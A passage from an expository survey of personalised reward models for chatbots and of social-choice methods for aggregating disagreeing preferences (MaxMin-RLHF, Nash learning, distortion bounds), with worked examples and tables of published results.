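The rules about weights also limit whom PAL can represent. Every ideal point has to lie between the prototypes, so the model can't distinguish Ann from someone who wants even shorter replies. If no prototype reflects a taste for humour, the model can't represent someone who cares only about humour, however many questions she answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding prototypes as new people arrive, but they leave that for later work.

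In another version, each prototype depends on the prompt, so the same person can want short answers to factual questions and long ones about her health. Chen and colleagues used it for their best-known result, on a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts:

| Method | Accuracy for known users | Accuracy for new users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled direct preference optimisation | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised version (P-DPO), one vector per user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
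| P-DPO, five clusters of users | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL is 1.7 percentage points better than P-DPO for known users and 36 points better for new ones. But PAL had ten answers from each new user, while P-DPO treats all new users alike, so the 36-point gap shows that ten answers are much better than none. The test was also easy because the labels were based on summary length rather than real annotators' tastes. A majority always preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones, and PAL had two prototypes to match these two tastes.

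Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that newcomers won't need to answer many questions. In a simplified version of the model, with enough known users, the number of comparisons each person must supply grows in proportion to K. Without prototypes, it grows with the number of dimensions in the underlying representation, which is often hundreds or thousands.

### Weights on shared base rewards

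Cai and colleagues' own method, Meta Reward Modeling, stores weights too, but it applies them to scores instead of ideal points:

r(x, i) = w₁(i) φ₁(x) + … + w_K(i) φ_K(x)

Each φ is a base reward that the method learns from everyone. Barreto and colleagues' reward features have the same form. The formula allows negative weights, so a single base reward for brevity could serve both Ann, with a weight of +3, and Ben, with −3. Two base rewards were enough in Cai and colleagues' experiments, and adding more made little difference.

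When someone has given only a few answers, her fitted weights depend heavily on where the fitting starts. Cai and colleagues therefore train the starting point, an approach known as *meta-learning*. For each user in the training data, the method moves her weights one small step from a common starting point to better fit 10% of her comparisons, then tests the new weights on the rest. It then adjusts the starting point and the base rewards so that the same step would have led to better predictions, giving extra influence to the users it predicted worst. For a new user, the method takes the same kind of step from the trained starting point. Without this stage, accuracy on PRISM fell from about 65% to 63%.

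### Written profiles and memories

A system can also store text about each person. SynthesizeMe, by Michael Ryan and colleagues, prompts a language model to reason about a user's past choices and write a description of her, which guides a model that judges replies. A simpler method stores the choices themselves and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new prompt, as Dong and colleagues did with the three closest.

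A person can read and correct a written profile of their preferences, which they can't do with a list of weights. The profile can also include the reason for a preference, such as that the person reads on a phone, which a numerical weight leaves out.

Some designs still use numbers but give each one a readable name. *FaST* (2025), designed for cases where each person has supplied little data, scores explanations on qualities such as practicality, abstractness and emotional engagement. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *P-GenRM* that a small, fixed set of principles oversimplifies preferences that vary between situations. Their objection seems right for a general assistant, though a person's preferences are easier to learn from a few answers when the list of qualities is fixed.

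A profile is only useful if the model can work out what it implies for the question at hand. Knowing that someone once asked about marathon training may or may not help with her question about breakfast. (A model that knows a user's opinions may also start echoing them, which is a different problem.)

### Choosing what to ask a newcomer

Most people won't answer many questions before they start using a chatbot, so the choice of questions matters. A useful question is one that people with different tastes would answer differently. Nearly everyone prefers a correct reply to a garbled one, so the system learns almost nothing about a person by asking them to compare the two.

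The two-prototype example shows how much the choice of question can matter. If a newcomer is either an Ann or a Ben, and she picks the reply at 0.25 over the one at 1.75, the odds that she is an Ann go up by a factor of 20. If the system instead shows her replies at 0.9 and 1.1, an Ann picks the shorter one only 60% of the time, and one answer changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. She would have to pick the shorter reply seven or eight times in a row to provide as much evidence as the single choice between 0.25 and 1.75.

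*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) studies how to pick such comparisons when a person's profile is a set of weights on several qualities, such as (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). In one example, the error in the estimated weights fell from 0.24 after five rounds to 0.17 after ten and 0.07 after twenty.

Answering twenty questions is a lot of work for someone who wants a recipe. A system that has learned from other people how to generalise from a few examples may need to ask fewer questions. Dong and colleagues tested one such system, called group preference optimisation. With 30 to 300 comparisons from each new user, it came close to the accuracy of personal reward models trained on the full dataset of about 100,000 comparisons. But the users were simulated by reward models, so their answers didn't vary with fatigue or changes of mind, as real people's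 answers can.

### From a learned taste to a reply

Once a system has a personal reward, it still has to write something the person likes. It could fine-tune a copy of the language model for each user. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider that this takes too many resources for large numbers of people, and they describe three methods that need fewer.

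*Best-of-N sampling* writes N replies and shows the user the one with the highest personal score. It is simple but slow.

*Guided decoding* uses the reward while the model is writing. At each step, the system takes the most likely next words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words) and picks the one with the highest value of

log(probability under the language model) + λ × personal reward

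where λ sets how much the reward counts. If the model gives "Certainly" a 50% chance of being the first word and "Yes" a 30% chance, their logarithms are −0.7 and −1.2. With λ = 1, a personal reward that puts "Yes" one point ahead is enough to reverse the order. The difficulty is that most reward models learn from complete replies, and the first word reveals little about how good the rest will be.

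*Prompting* skips the reward model. The system puts some of the person's past choices into the prompt, and the language model infers the pattern from them.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares picking the best of several samples with guided decoding on nine datasets, measuring how closely the output overlaps with a reference text. Given 64 samples, its personal ranking model picked better replies than any of four general reward models on every dataset, though its lead over the best of them was small (0.010 to 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1). Guided decoding achieved little of the gain that came from choosing among samples. On seven datasets, it did better than a single ordinary sample but worse than picking the best of four samples.

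### Whether personal rewards predict better than a pooled one

Cai and colleagues compared most of these designs on choices by real people. PRISM has many users with a few conversations each. For the Reddit summaries, they used 40 annotators and this time kept the annotators' actual choices. The table gives accuracy for new users, who supplied about three conversations each on PRISM and 50 comparisons each on Reddit.

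| Method | Stored about the person | PRISM | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | Nothing | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Variational preference learning | Inferred vector | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | Prototype weights | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | Weights on base rewards | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Written description | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older features | Weights on base rewards | 64.9% | 69.0% |
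| Meta Reward Modeling, newer features | Weights on base rewards | 65.2% | 69.6% |

On PRISM, only SynthesizeMe and Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled reward, and by no more than a point. LoRe also beats it on Reddit. Variational preference learning scores just below it on both datasets, and PAL, which did well when the labels followed length, scores two to three points below it. Meta Reward Modeling scores highest, but its best result also uses a newer pretrained model to represent the text, while most of its rivals used the older one. With the older model, it leads the best rival by about 0.4 points on both datasets.

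This may be because the methods can't learn much from so few answers, or because these datasets leave little to learn. Dong and colleagues point out that a personal reward can't be more accurate than the person is consistent, and that it's useful only if it beats the pooled one. The five most active Reddit annotators agreed with their own majority 81% to 87% of the time, which leaves little room for a personal reward to do better. PRISM users disagree more, but some of them gave the same reply very different ratings on different occasions, so the limit on accuracy there may be low. Chen and colleagues add that developers often give annotators strict rubrics, in which case the data reflects the rubric more than anyone's taste.

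Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on the Reddit summaries and two synthetic datasets. Personalisation helped a great deal on synthetic data with strong, consistent disagreements, and the gap between methods reached 36% where users disagreed most. Giving each user a separate reward model worked well because these users had supplied plenty of data. A method that combined a shared reward with a vector for each user did up to 6% better. On the Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods performed about equally, except for retrieving past examples. That method performed close to chance on all three datasets, perhaps because the model they used, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, was too weak to learn from examples in its prompt.

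Averages can also hide people with unusual tastes. One simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled reward worked poorly for her, her own reward model worked well, and the combined method fell in between. Cai and colleagues report that even their method predicted only 38% of choices correctly for the tenth of PRISM users with the lowest accuracy. Much of this could be due to chance, because each person had so few test comparisons. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest tenth would still average about 37%.

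Personalising a reward model may also weaken its general abilities. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on individual synthetic users, its scores on standard tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. The scores hardly changed when they fine-tuned on the Reddit summaries, where there was less to learn. It isn't clear how much of the drop came from personalisation itself, because networks often lose old skills when they train on narrow new data, and a pooled reward fitted to the same data might have lost some too.

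### A benchmark for personal preferences

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build a test that depends only on personal preference. They took 2,830 questions that people had asked about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points that the asker wanted an answer to cover. For each question, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one reply that covered those points and another that avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first reply higher.

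The best result in any of the three domains was 75.94%, which Ma and colleagues present as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation. But by default, the reward models saw only the question and the two replies. The score therefore measures how well a model can guess a user's preferences without any information about that user.

Human annotators also rated the preferred replies as more helpful, scoring them between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones. This gap is much smaller than the one for the personal criteria (about 4.9 against 1.5), but a reward model could use it to beat chance without any information about the user. The top-scoring model, Gemini 3 Flash, also generated the replies.

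When Ma and colleagues added ten items from the user's history to the input, the reward models became less accurate. They then trained a separate model to turn the history into a short list of what the user would probably want from this answer. With that list, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than with no information about the user. Given the user's actual list of points, they were nearly perfect. Inferring what someone wants today from what she asked about before therefore seems much harder than judging a reply against a clear statement of her wishes.

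The methods built for personalisation did poorly on this benchmark, and PAL was right only about half the time. But this isn't a fair test of them, because the benchmark has just one question per user and Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed for several.

### Better predictions without better replies

Developers usually compare personal reward models by how often they predict a person's choice. Rezk and colleagues checked whether this tells them which model will produce the best replies. They first measured how well each reward ranks pairs of Reddit summaries by itself, and then how well it ranks them when combined with a language model's own probabilities, as in guided decoding. These are results for the largest language model they tried on this data, with 1.7 billion parameters:

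| Reward | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in guided decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 64.6% |
| Pooled | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| A small network per user | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF (collaborative filtering) | 65.3% | 49.7% |

LoRe kept nearly all of its accuracy. The other rewards in the table made the language model worse at ranking the summaries than it was with no reward. The two columns were only weakly correlated across methods (a rank correlation between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model). On PRISM, a pooled reward predicted 77.9% of choices correctly, compared with 74.3% for the best personal reward.

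Ranking two existing replies is a different task from writing a good one, so Rezk and colleagues built a test from researchers' abstracts and titles. The system writes a title for each abstract, and the score depends on how many words it shares with the researcher's own title. Reward models whose ranking accuracy differed by 20 points led to titles with almost the same scores. Once the language model had at least 3 billion parameters, retrieving a few of the researcher's earlier examples and adding them to the prompt worked better than any reward model. With 7 billion parameters, the lead was about 3 points out of 100.

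This is good evidence against choosing a reward model by its accuracy, but titles are an odd measure of taste. In each training pair, the rejected title came from a different paper on a similar topic. A reward model could learn to pick the right title by checking which one matches the abstract, without learning anything about the author's style. That would explain why better accuracy didn't lead to better titles. The advantage of prompting is easier to believe, because language models have become much better at learning from examples in a prompt. This may be why retrieval did so badly for Dong and colleagues, who used an older model.

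Ma and colleagues claim that their benchmark predicts the quality of replies. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the resulting replies. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 samples and 0.37 when it was used to train the language model. These correlations are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but a random ordering of six models would reach at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time.

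All of these studies also use a stand-in for the user's verdict, such as word overlap or another model's judgment. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) suggests that such stand-ins are poor. Reward models trained to predict how people rate personalised replies reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with the actual ratings, and stronger language models did about as well. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately. The paper concludes that ideally the person a reply is for should judge it, which few experiments have done.

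### Privacy and anonymous feedback

Learning a personal reward requires a record of what someone likes, and this record can reveal more than she meant to share. Someone could learn a lot about her from her choices between replies about religion, illness or politics, even with her name removed. Dong and colleagues note that researchers have collected personal data from Reddit and Twitter that they can't release for privacy reasons, and that a real service would need strong safeguards against misuse.

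Designs that store a few weights have an advantage here, because the weights could stay on the user's own device while the developer keeps the shared map and base rewards. The weights can still reveal a user's political leanings if one of the prototypes represents a political outlook.

Kalra and colleagues try to avoid recording who gave the original feedback. Their method works with simulated machines instead of chatbots, so the crowd compares recordings of behaviour. It gives each recording a position φ and, for every comparison, computes

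d = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)

It then applies principal component analysis to all the d's to find the few directions in which they vary most. Each direction, and its opposite, becomes a possible preference. A new user answers some comparisons, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict her answers.

This is consistent with the proofs that anonymous comparisons can't generally reveal how much people disagree. When Ann picks a short reply over a long one, she contributes some d, and when Ben picks the long one, he contributes −d. The average is zero, so a pooled reward shows no preference. But the d's are spread widely along the direction of length, so the analysis identifies length as a direction. Cal and Dee, who choose at random, would produce the same spread and the same direction. Reversing a choice only changes the sign of d, so people's choices affect the directions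 only by shifting the average. Otherwise the directions reflect how the recordings differ from each other.

The method therefore doesn't learn whether anyone in the crowd cares about length, how many people do, or how strongly. It learns what it needs to know about the new user from her own answers, which are all known to come from one person, unlike the crowd's anonymous answers.

This worked well for predicting choices. With a simulated arm that could reach for four targets, the anonymous version predicted new users' choices 93.5% of the time, against 93.0% for a version that knew who had supplied each comparison in the training data. Getting a robot to do what the user wanted was much harder, as the kitchen tasks show:

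| Possible tasks | Choices predicted, anonymous | Choices predicted, with identities | Task success, anonymous | Task success, with identities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 100% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 83% | 84% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | 72% | 78% | 5% | 66% |

With three tasks, removing the users' identities lowered accuracy in predicting choices by about one point but cut the robot's success by more than half. Kalra and colleagues used the identities to train the part of the system that represents behaviour, so that recordings the same person had chosen ended up close together. Without the identities, the recordings' positions were still good enough to predict which of two a user would prefer, but they were much less useful for training a robot to do the task. These users were also unusually simple, since each wanted only one thing.

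## Choosing one answer for people who disagree

A personal score lets a chatbot give Ann short replies and Ben long ones. But some choices apply to everyone, such as the default for new users or a rule about which requests to refuse. Suppose a developer must decide how a chatbot responds when someone asks how to pick a lock. It could explain fully (A), explain only the general principles (B) or refuse (C). Group 1, which is 60% of the people affected, mostly wants the information. Group 2, the other 40%, worries about burglars.

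| Option | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average | Value to the worse-off group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: full explanation | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| B: principles only | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 4 |
| C: refusal | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

An *aggregation rule* turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. If everyone reliably picks the option they value more, A beats each of the other options by 60% to 40%, so majority voting chooses A. The Borda count, which a pooled reward follows, also chooses A, with scores of 0.57 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.43 for C. Choosing the option with the highest average value gives B, and protecting the worst-off group gives C. The developer still has to choose between these rules, even knowing everyone's preferences exactly.

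If each group got its favourite, the average would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.0, higher than with any single option. This is why personal matters such as reply length don't need a vote. Separate answers don't help with lock picking, because group 2 cares about what the chatbot tells other people.

Majority voting keeps the larger group from being overruled and doesn't require measuring how much anyone cares. But it can produce a bad result for a minority with a lot at stake. Here group 2 gets nothing, although moving from A to B would give it 4 points and take only 1 from group 1.

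### Comparing one person's gain with another's

If we multiply group 2's numbers by 10, it values A, B and C at 0, 40 and 50. The average for A is still 6, but B rises to 21.4 and C to 23, so C replaces B as the option with the highest average. Yet group 2 would still rank the options in the same order and accept the same gambles. On both scales, it values B for certain as much as a gamble with an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of A.

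So the developer can't learn from group 2's choices whether its 5 should count as 5 or as 50 next to group 1's numbers. This is the problem of *interpersonal comparison*. Measuring how consistently people choose doesn't solve it either, since someone can consistently pick an option she hardly cares about.

The rules differ in how far they require the groups' numbers to be comparable. Majority voting and the Borda count don't require it at all, and still choose A. Averaging requires a common unit, and protecting the worst-off group requires a common zero as well. If we add 6 to each of group 2's original numbers, every option's average rises by 2.4 and B still has the highest. But the worst-off rule switches from C to B, because group 1 is now the worse-off group under both options. A reward learned from comparisons between replies has an arbitrary zero point, so a developer who wants to protect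 the worst-off group has to set the zero some other way.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for averaging in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over gambles are consistent enough to represent as maximising expected utility, and that the collective preferences are consistent in the same way and treat people symmetrically. He also assumed that if every individual is indifferent between two gambles, the collective preferences are too. He proved that under these conditions the collective ranking must follow the sum of individual utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out these conditions and uses them to motivate adding up users' values in RLHF.

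The result is strong given how modest the conditions look, but it doesn't provide the common unit. Treating people symmetrically makes sense only once we have decided that 1 point for Ann equals 1 point for Ben. The conditions also exclude people who have no settled preference between some options, like the emigrant who couldn't rank democracy against material security.

One convention rescales everyone's values to run from 0 to 1. Group 1 then values A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0, and group 2 values them at 0, 0.8 and 1. B wins under both the average rule and the worst-off rule. However, rescaling treats someone who is mildly curious about locks as having as much at stake as someone whose neighbour has just had a break-in.

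A developer who gives up on comparing strengths of preference and uses only rankings runs into a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
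- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting on pairs fails because it doesn't always produce a ranking. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but the order of two replies can depend on how people rank a third. Collective choice is still possible under Arrow's theorem, but a developer must give up one of the conditions or use more than rankings. Using strengths of preference again requires a common unit to compare them between people.

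### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off rule to language models. To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts her choices. It then retrains each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. Next, it trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

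In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive reviews and 20% were for short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict is fairly easy to resolve because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas no option satisfies both in the lock-picking example.

In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a pooled reward model correctly predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second, which is worse than random guessing.

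They then used GPT-4 to measure how often each trained model beat the starting model. For these two groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons. Ordinary RLHF won 56.0% and 52.0% after training on equal numbers, and 55.1% and 45.1% after training at ten to one. Across three such tests, MaxMin-RLHF had a higher win rate than the equal-numbers version for all six groups, by 0.8 to 8 points. But each test used only 50 prompts, so every win rate has a standard error of about 7 points and the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

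The rule protects a group however small it is, which can leave everyone else much worse off. If group 2 shrank to 1% of the population, the rule would still choose C. The other 99% would each lose 4 points compared with B so that group 2 could gain one. The rule also doesn't protect someone whose tastes differ from those of everyone else in her group, because it uses only the reward fitted to the group as a whole.

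### Beating every alternative

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a model to predict the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one reply to another, instead of giving each reply its own score. They then look for a policy (a way of choosing replies, possibly at random) that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. Two players who both use this policy are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by switching. In practice, they train the language model to win more often against replies from a blend of its current and initial versions.

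The method's main advantage is that it can handle cycles in preferences. Munos and colleagues imagine three types of user and three replies, A, B and C. The first type always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. Each type picks at random when comparing any other pair. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of users, a model trained on a pooled reward always gives A. If the first type became slightly more common than the other two, the model would switch entirely to B. Nash learning instead gives A, B and C 35%, 35% and 30% of the time, and these shares change gradually with the population.

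Munos and colleagues think this reflects the diversity of human preferences better. That is true of their example, but Nash learning mixes replies only when none beats all the others. In the lock-picking example, A beats both other replies, so Nash learning chooses A every time, as majority voting does. Nash learning keeps the choice between two replies from depending on which other replies annotators happened to compare, but it doesn't protect a minority that consistently loses.

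The result changes if people choose less reliably. Suppose they follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the values in the table as scores. Group 1 then picks A over B only 73% of the time, because the gap is one point, while group 2 picks B over A 98% of the time. Overall, B beats A in 55% of comparisons and C in 70%, so Nash learning and the Borda count both choose B, the option with the highest average value. Group 1's inconsistent choices give some information about how little the difference between A and B matters to it.

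### How much average value a rule can lose

A rule that uses comparisons instead of values can miss the option with the highest average value. Distortion is the ratio of the best achievable average to the average the rule achieves. In the lock-picking example with reliable choices, choosing A gives a distortion of 7.0 / 6.0, or about 1.17.

Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a lower worst-case distortion than Nash learning does. Its worst-case distortion is about 2.5 when β is 5, where β measures how reliably people's choices follow their values.

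The proof starts from the fact that Nash learning's policy wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value. A win rate of one half doesn't mean the two averages are equal, because the logistic curve isn't straight. For positive gaps in value, the curve lies below a straight line with slope β/4 and above the line that joins its two ends. Nash learning's average value can therefore fall short of the highest by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the two slopes, which matches the best possible guarantee.

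| Method | Worst-case distortion without a limit on drift | With a limit on drift from the reference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash learning | The best possible, about β/2 for large β | The same |
| RLHF and direct preference optimisation | At least about β for large β, at most the square of Nash learning's | Can grow exponentially with β |

The guarantee for Nash learning holds for any reference model, any limit on drift and any way of choosing pairs to compare, but it assumes plentiful data, Bradley-Terry choices with the same β for everyone, and a language model flexible enough to reach the equilibrium. Direct preference optimisation has the same bounds as RLHF because the two are equivalent in this analysis.

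RLHF's exponential losses occur when annotators mostly compare replies that the reference model rarely gives. The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses three replies, which we can illustrate with β = 10:

| Reply | Value to 99.98% of users | Value to 0.02% of users | Average value | Chance of beating Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.022% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.025% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

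Suppose nearly every comparison involves Z. Then Y gets a slightly higher score than X, because it beats Z slightly more often. If the reference model almost never gives Z, the limit on drift keeps Z out of reach, and RLHF is left choosing between X and Y. It chooses Y, which is worth 500 times less on average. Nash learning would use the direct comparison between X and Y, which X wins 73% of the time. (If annotators' pairs come from a distribution that links the two replies, RLHF's worst-case distortion has no limit at all, even for a fixed β.)

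In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that this mismatch causes the exponential losses. They study a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. In a representative range of penalty strengths, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is the most that the log-probability of a reply can differ between the comparison data and the reference model. If the data and the model match, RLHF achieves the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. The researchers conclude that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

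That makes RLHF look much safer when developers collect comparisons of the model's own replies, as is standard, than when they reuse comparisons of another model's replies. It also weakens the case for switching to Nash learning, at least for a developer who cares only about the average.

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) instead assumes that people rank the replies, and that each person values a reply as a weighted sum of its features. Its guarantees depend on the number of features instead of the number of replies. This is useful for language models, which can produce an enormous number of replies, many of them near copies.

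A rule with low distortion does well on average across everyone, but it can still fail group 2. A rule with a distortion of 1 would choose B even though group 2 prefers C.

### Guarantees for each group

A guarantee for the whole population allows some groups to do very badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the best possible guarantee to every group on a list that the developer draws up in advance. It compares each group's average value with what the group would get from the best single policy for it. The guarantee can hold for every group because the system gives different replies to users in different groups.

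This is difficult because groups overlap. A parent who works from home belongs to at least two groups but gets only one reply. Training separately for every combination of six groups could mean 64 training problems, each with little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one set of reply probabilities for each group and give each user a weighted blend of the sets for her groups. After she makes one comparison, they update those sets and give more weight to the ones that did better than the blend. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. It is also inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so protecting a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 50 times as many comparisons as protecting one that makes up 50%.

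If almost everyone in a group shares a favourite reply that the limit on drift permits, the group's distortion approaches 1. Distortion for the population as a whole can fall below 1. If people in the lock-picking example cared only about their own replies, giving A to group 1 and C to group 2 would average 8.0, compared with 7.0 for the best single option.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" that the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 produced while playing 16 personas. They combined each persona's ratings at random into sets covering all six answers, and treated the resulting 1,497 sets as respondents. Each respondent used for training, real or artificial, supplied one simulated comparison. The table gives the average distortion for whichever group did worst:

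| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their method, with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Their method, without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, picking at random was better for the worst-off group than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those methods raised the overall average but left several groups worse off than random coffee would have. (Random choice did badly in the other test partly because two of the six answers were wrong.)

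These results are exploratory. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved sample, which they then left out of the test. They also treated people's ratings as comparable, so one person's 4 counts the same as another's. The guarantee doesn't cover groups missing from the list, and the method doesn't solve the lock-picking problem, where what one group hears matters to the other.

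### Keeping several rewards

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) postpone choosing a winner. They learn a small set of reward functions, weighted to match people's votes. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, then reward functions with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. They call this *pairwise calibration* and measure the error as the average squared difference between the two percentages.

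In the lock-picking example, a single reward that ranks the options A-B-C in effect predicts that everyone agrees with that ranking. Only 60% do, so its error is 0.4², or 0.16. Two rewards, one ranking A-B-C with weight 60% and one ranking C-B-A with weight 40%, together have no error.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a set of rewards whose size is proportional to 1/ε can reduce the error to ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (under a standard assumption), even for one prompt and with a full record of how people voted. In practice, they add one reward at a time, training each on the remaining error. In their experiments, the resulting sets had lower errors than the best possible single reward.

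The method needs no information about who made each judgment, so it may not find the views people actually hold. For example, five rewards weighted 20% each could rank the options A-B-C, A-C-B, B-A-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Together they would reproduce all three 60–40 votes in the lock-picking example, but none would match group 2's ranking. Halpern and colleagues accept that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the true mixture and aim only to find some calibrated set.

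They also show how to remove *outliers* without losing much calibration, because they want to exclude views that most annotators would strongly reject. Outliers are rewards that disagree with the population much more often than the best single reward does. But if 5% of people disagreed with everyone else about every pair, a reward that represented them perfectly could easily count as an outlier, because it would disagree with the population 95% of the time, compared with 5% for the majority's reward.

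When the output is shared, one way to use the set is to pick a reward at random according to its weight. With the two accurate rewards, the chatbot would give a full explanation 60% of the time and refuse 40% of the time. This protects each group's chance of getting its way. But both groups would be better off with the compromise, B, which is worth 9 to group 1 and 4 to group 2, while the random choice is worth 8 and 2 on average.

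### When people misreport their preferences

So far everyone has reported honestly. Suppose the developer asks people to rate each option from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the highest average. If group 2 claims to value B at 0 and C at 10, the averages become 6.0, 5.4 and 7.0, so C wins instead of B. If group 1 responds by giving 10 to A and 0 to the others, A wins with 6.0 against 4.0 for C. Group 2 then gets nothing, though it would have got 4 if both groups had been honest. When people exaggerate, a rule meant to account for how strongly they prefer each option can become majority voting.

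A cleverer rule doesn't entirely avoid this. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more options can win, any rule that picks a single winner without using chance either lets one person decide every outcome or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

The theorem does not apply to *random dictatorship* because this rule uses chance. The developer picks a person at random and follows her first choice, so lying about it can only hurt her. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that rewards honesty. In the lock-picking example, however, the rule produces the same 60–40 lottery between A and C, which is worse for both groups than B.

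The same paper cites a method by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the Median-of-MLEs, which is approximately immune to misreporting. Medians resist exaggeration better than averages do. Suppose five people want replies of 100, 150, 200, 400 and 500 words. If the last one claims to want 1,000, the average rises from 270 to 370, but the median stays at 200. However, the median also ignores a sincere extreme preference, even when a lot depends on it.

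In an assistance game with several people, the machine learns from what people do as well as from what they report. Fickinger and colleagues studied a version in which each person first acts for herself, and the machine then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. A person who pretends to like an option has to put up with it during the first stage, which should discourage annotators from choosing a reply they dislike just to defeat a rival. It is less effective against exaggeration, because someone in group 2 who always picks C to make her mild preference for C over B look strong is still picking her favourite. The machine also has to add up payoffs that it has inferred from each person separately, so it needs a common unit, which it can't get by watching them.

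## Showing, adopting or matching a range of views

In the lock-picking example, the chatbot has to choose one response, and one group will dislike it. Many contested questions don't force this choice. If someone asks whether her city should have more car-free streets, the chatbot can describe several positions in one reply without endorsing any of them.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three aims for a model that represents people with differing values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the work that followed, illustrates these aims with a question about car-free streets. In its hypothetical population, 50% want to expand these streets broadly (A), 30% want to expand them with exemptions (B), and 20% want to keep current access for cars (C).

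| Aim | What the model does | Formal target | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | Presents A, B and C in one reply | M(x) = W(x), the set of reasonable answers to question x | How many of the reasonable views the reply covers |
| Distributional | Answers A, B or C in 50%, 30% and 20% of replies | P_M(y) ≈ P_H(y) for every answer y | How far the model's shares are from people's |
| Steerable | Answers from a stated viewpoint a, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first | M(x, a) faithfully reflects a | Whether the answer fits independent evidence about that viewpoint |

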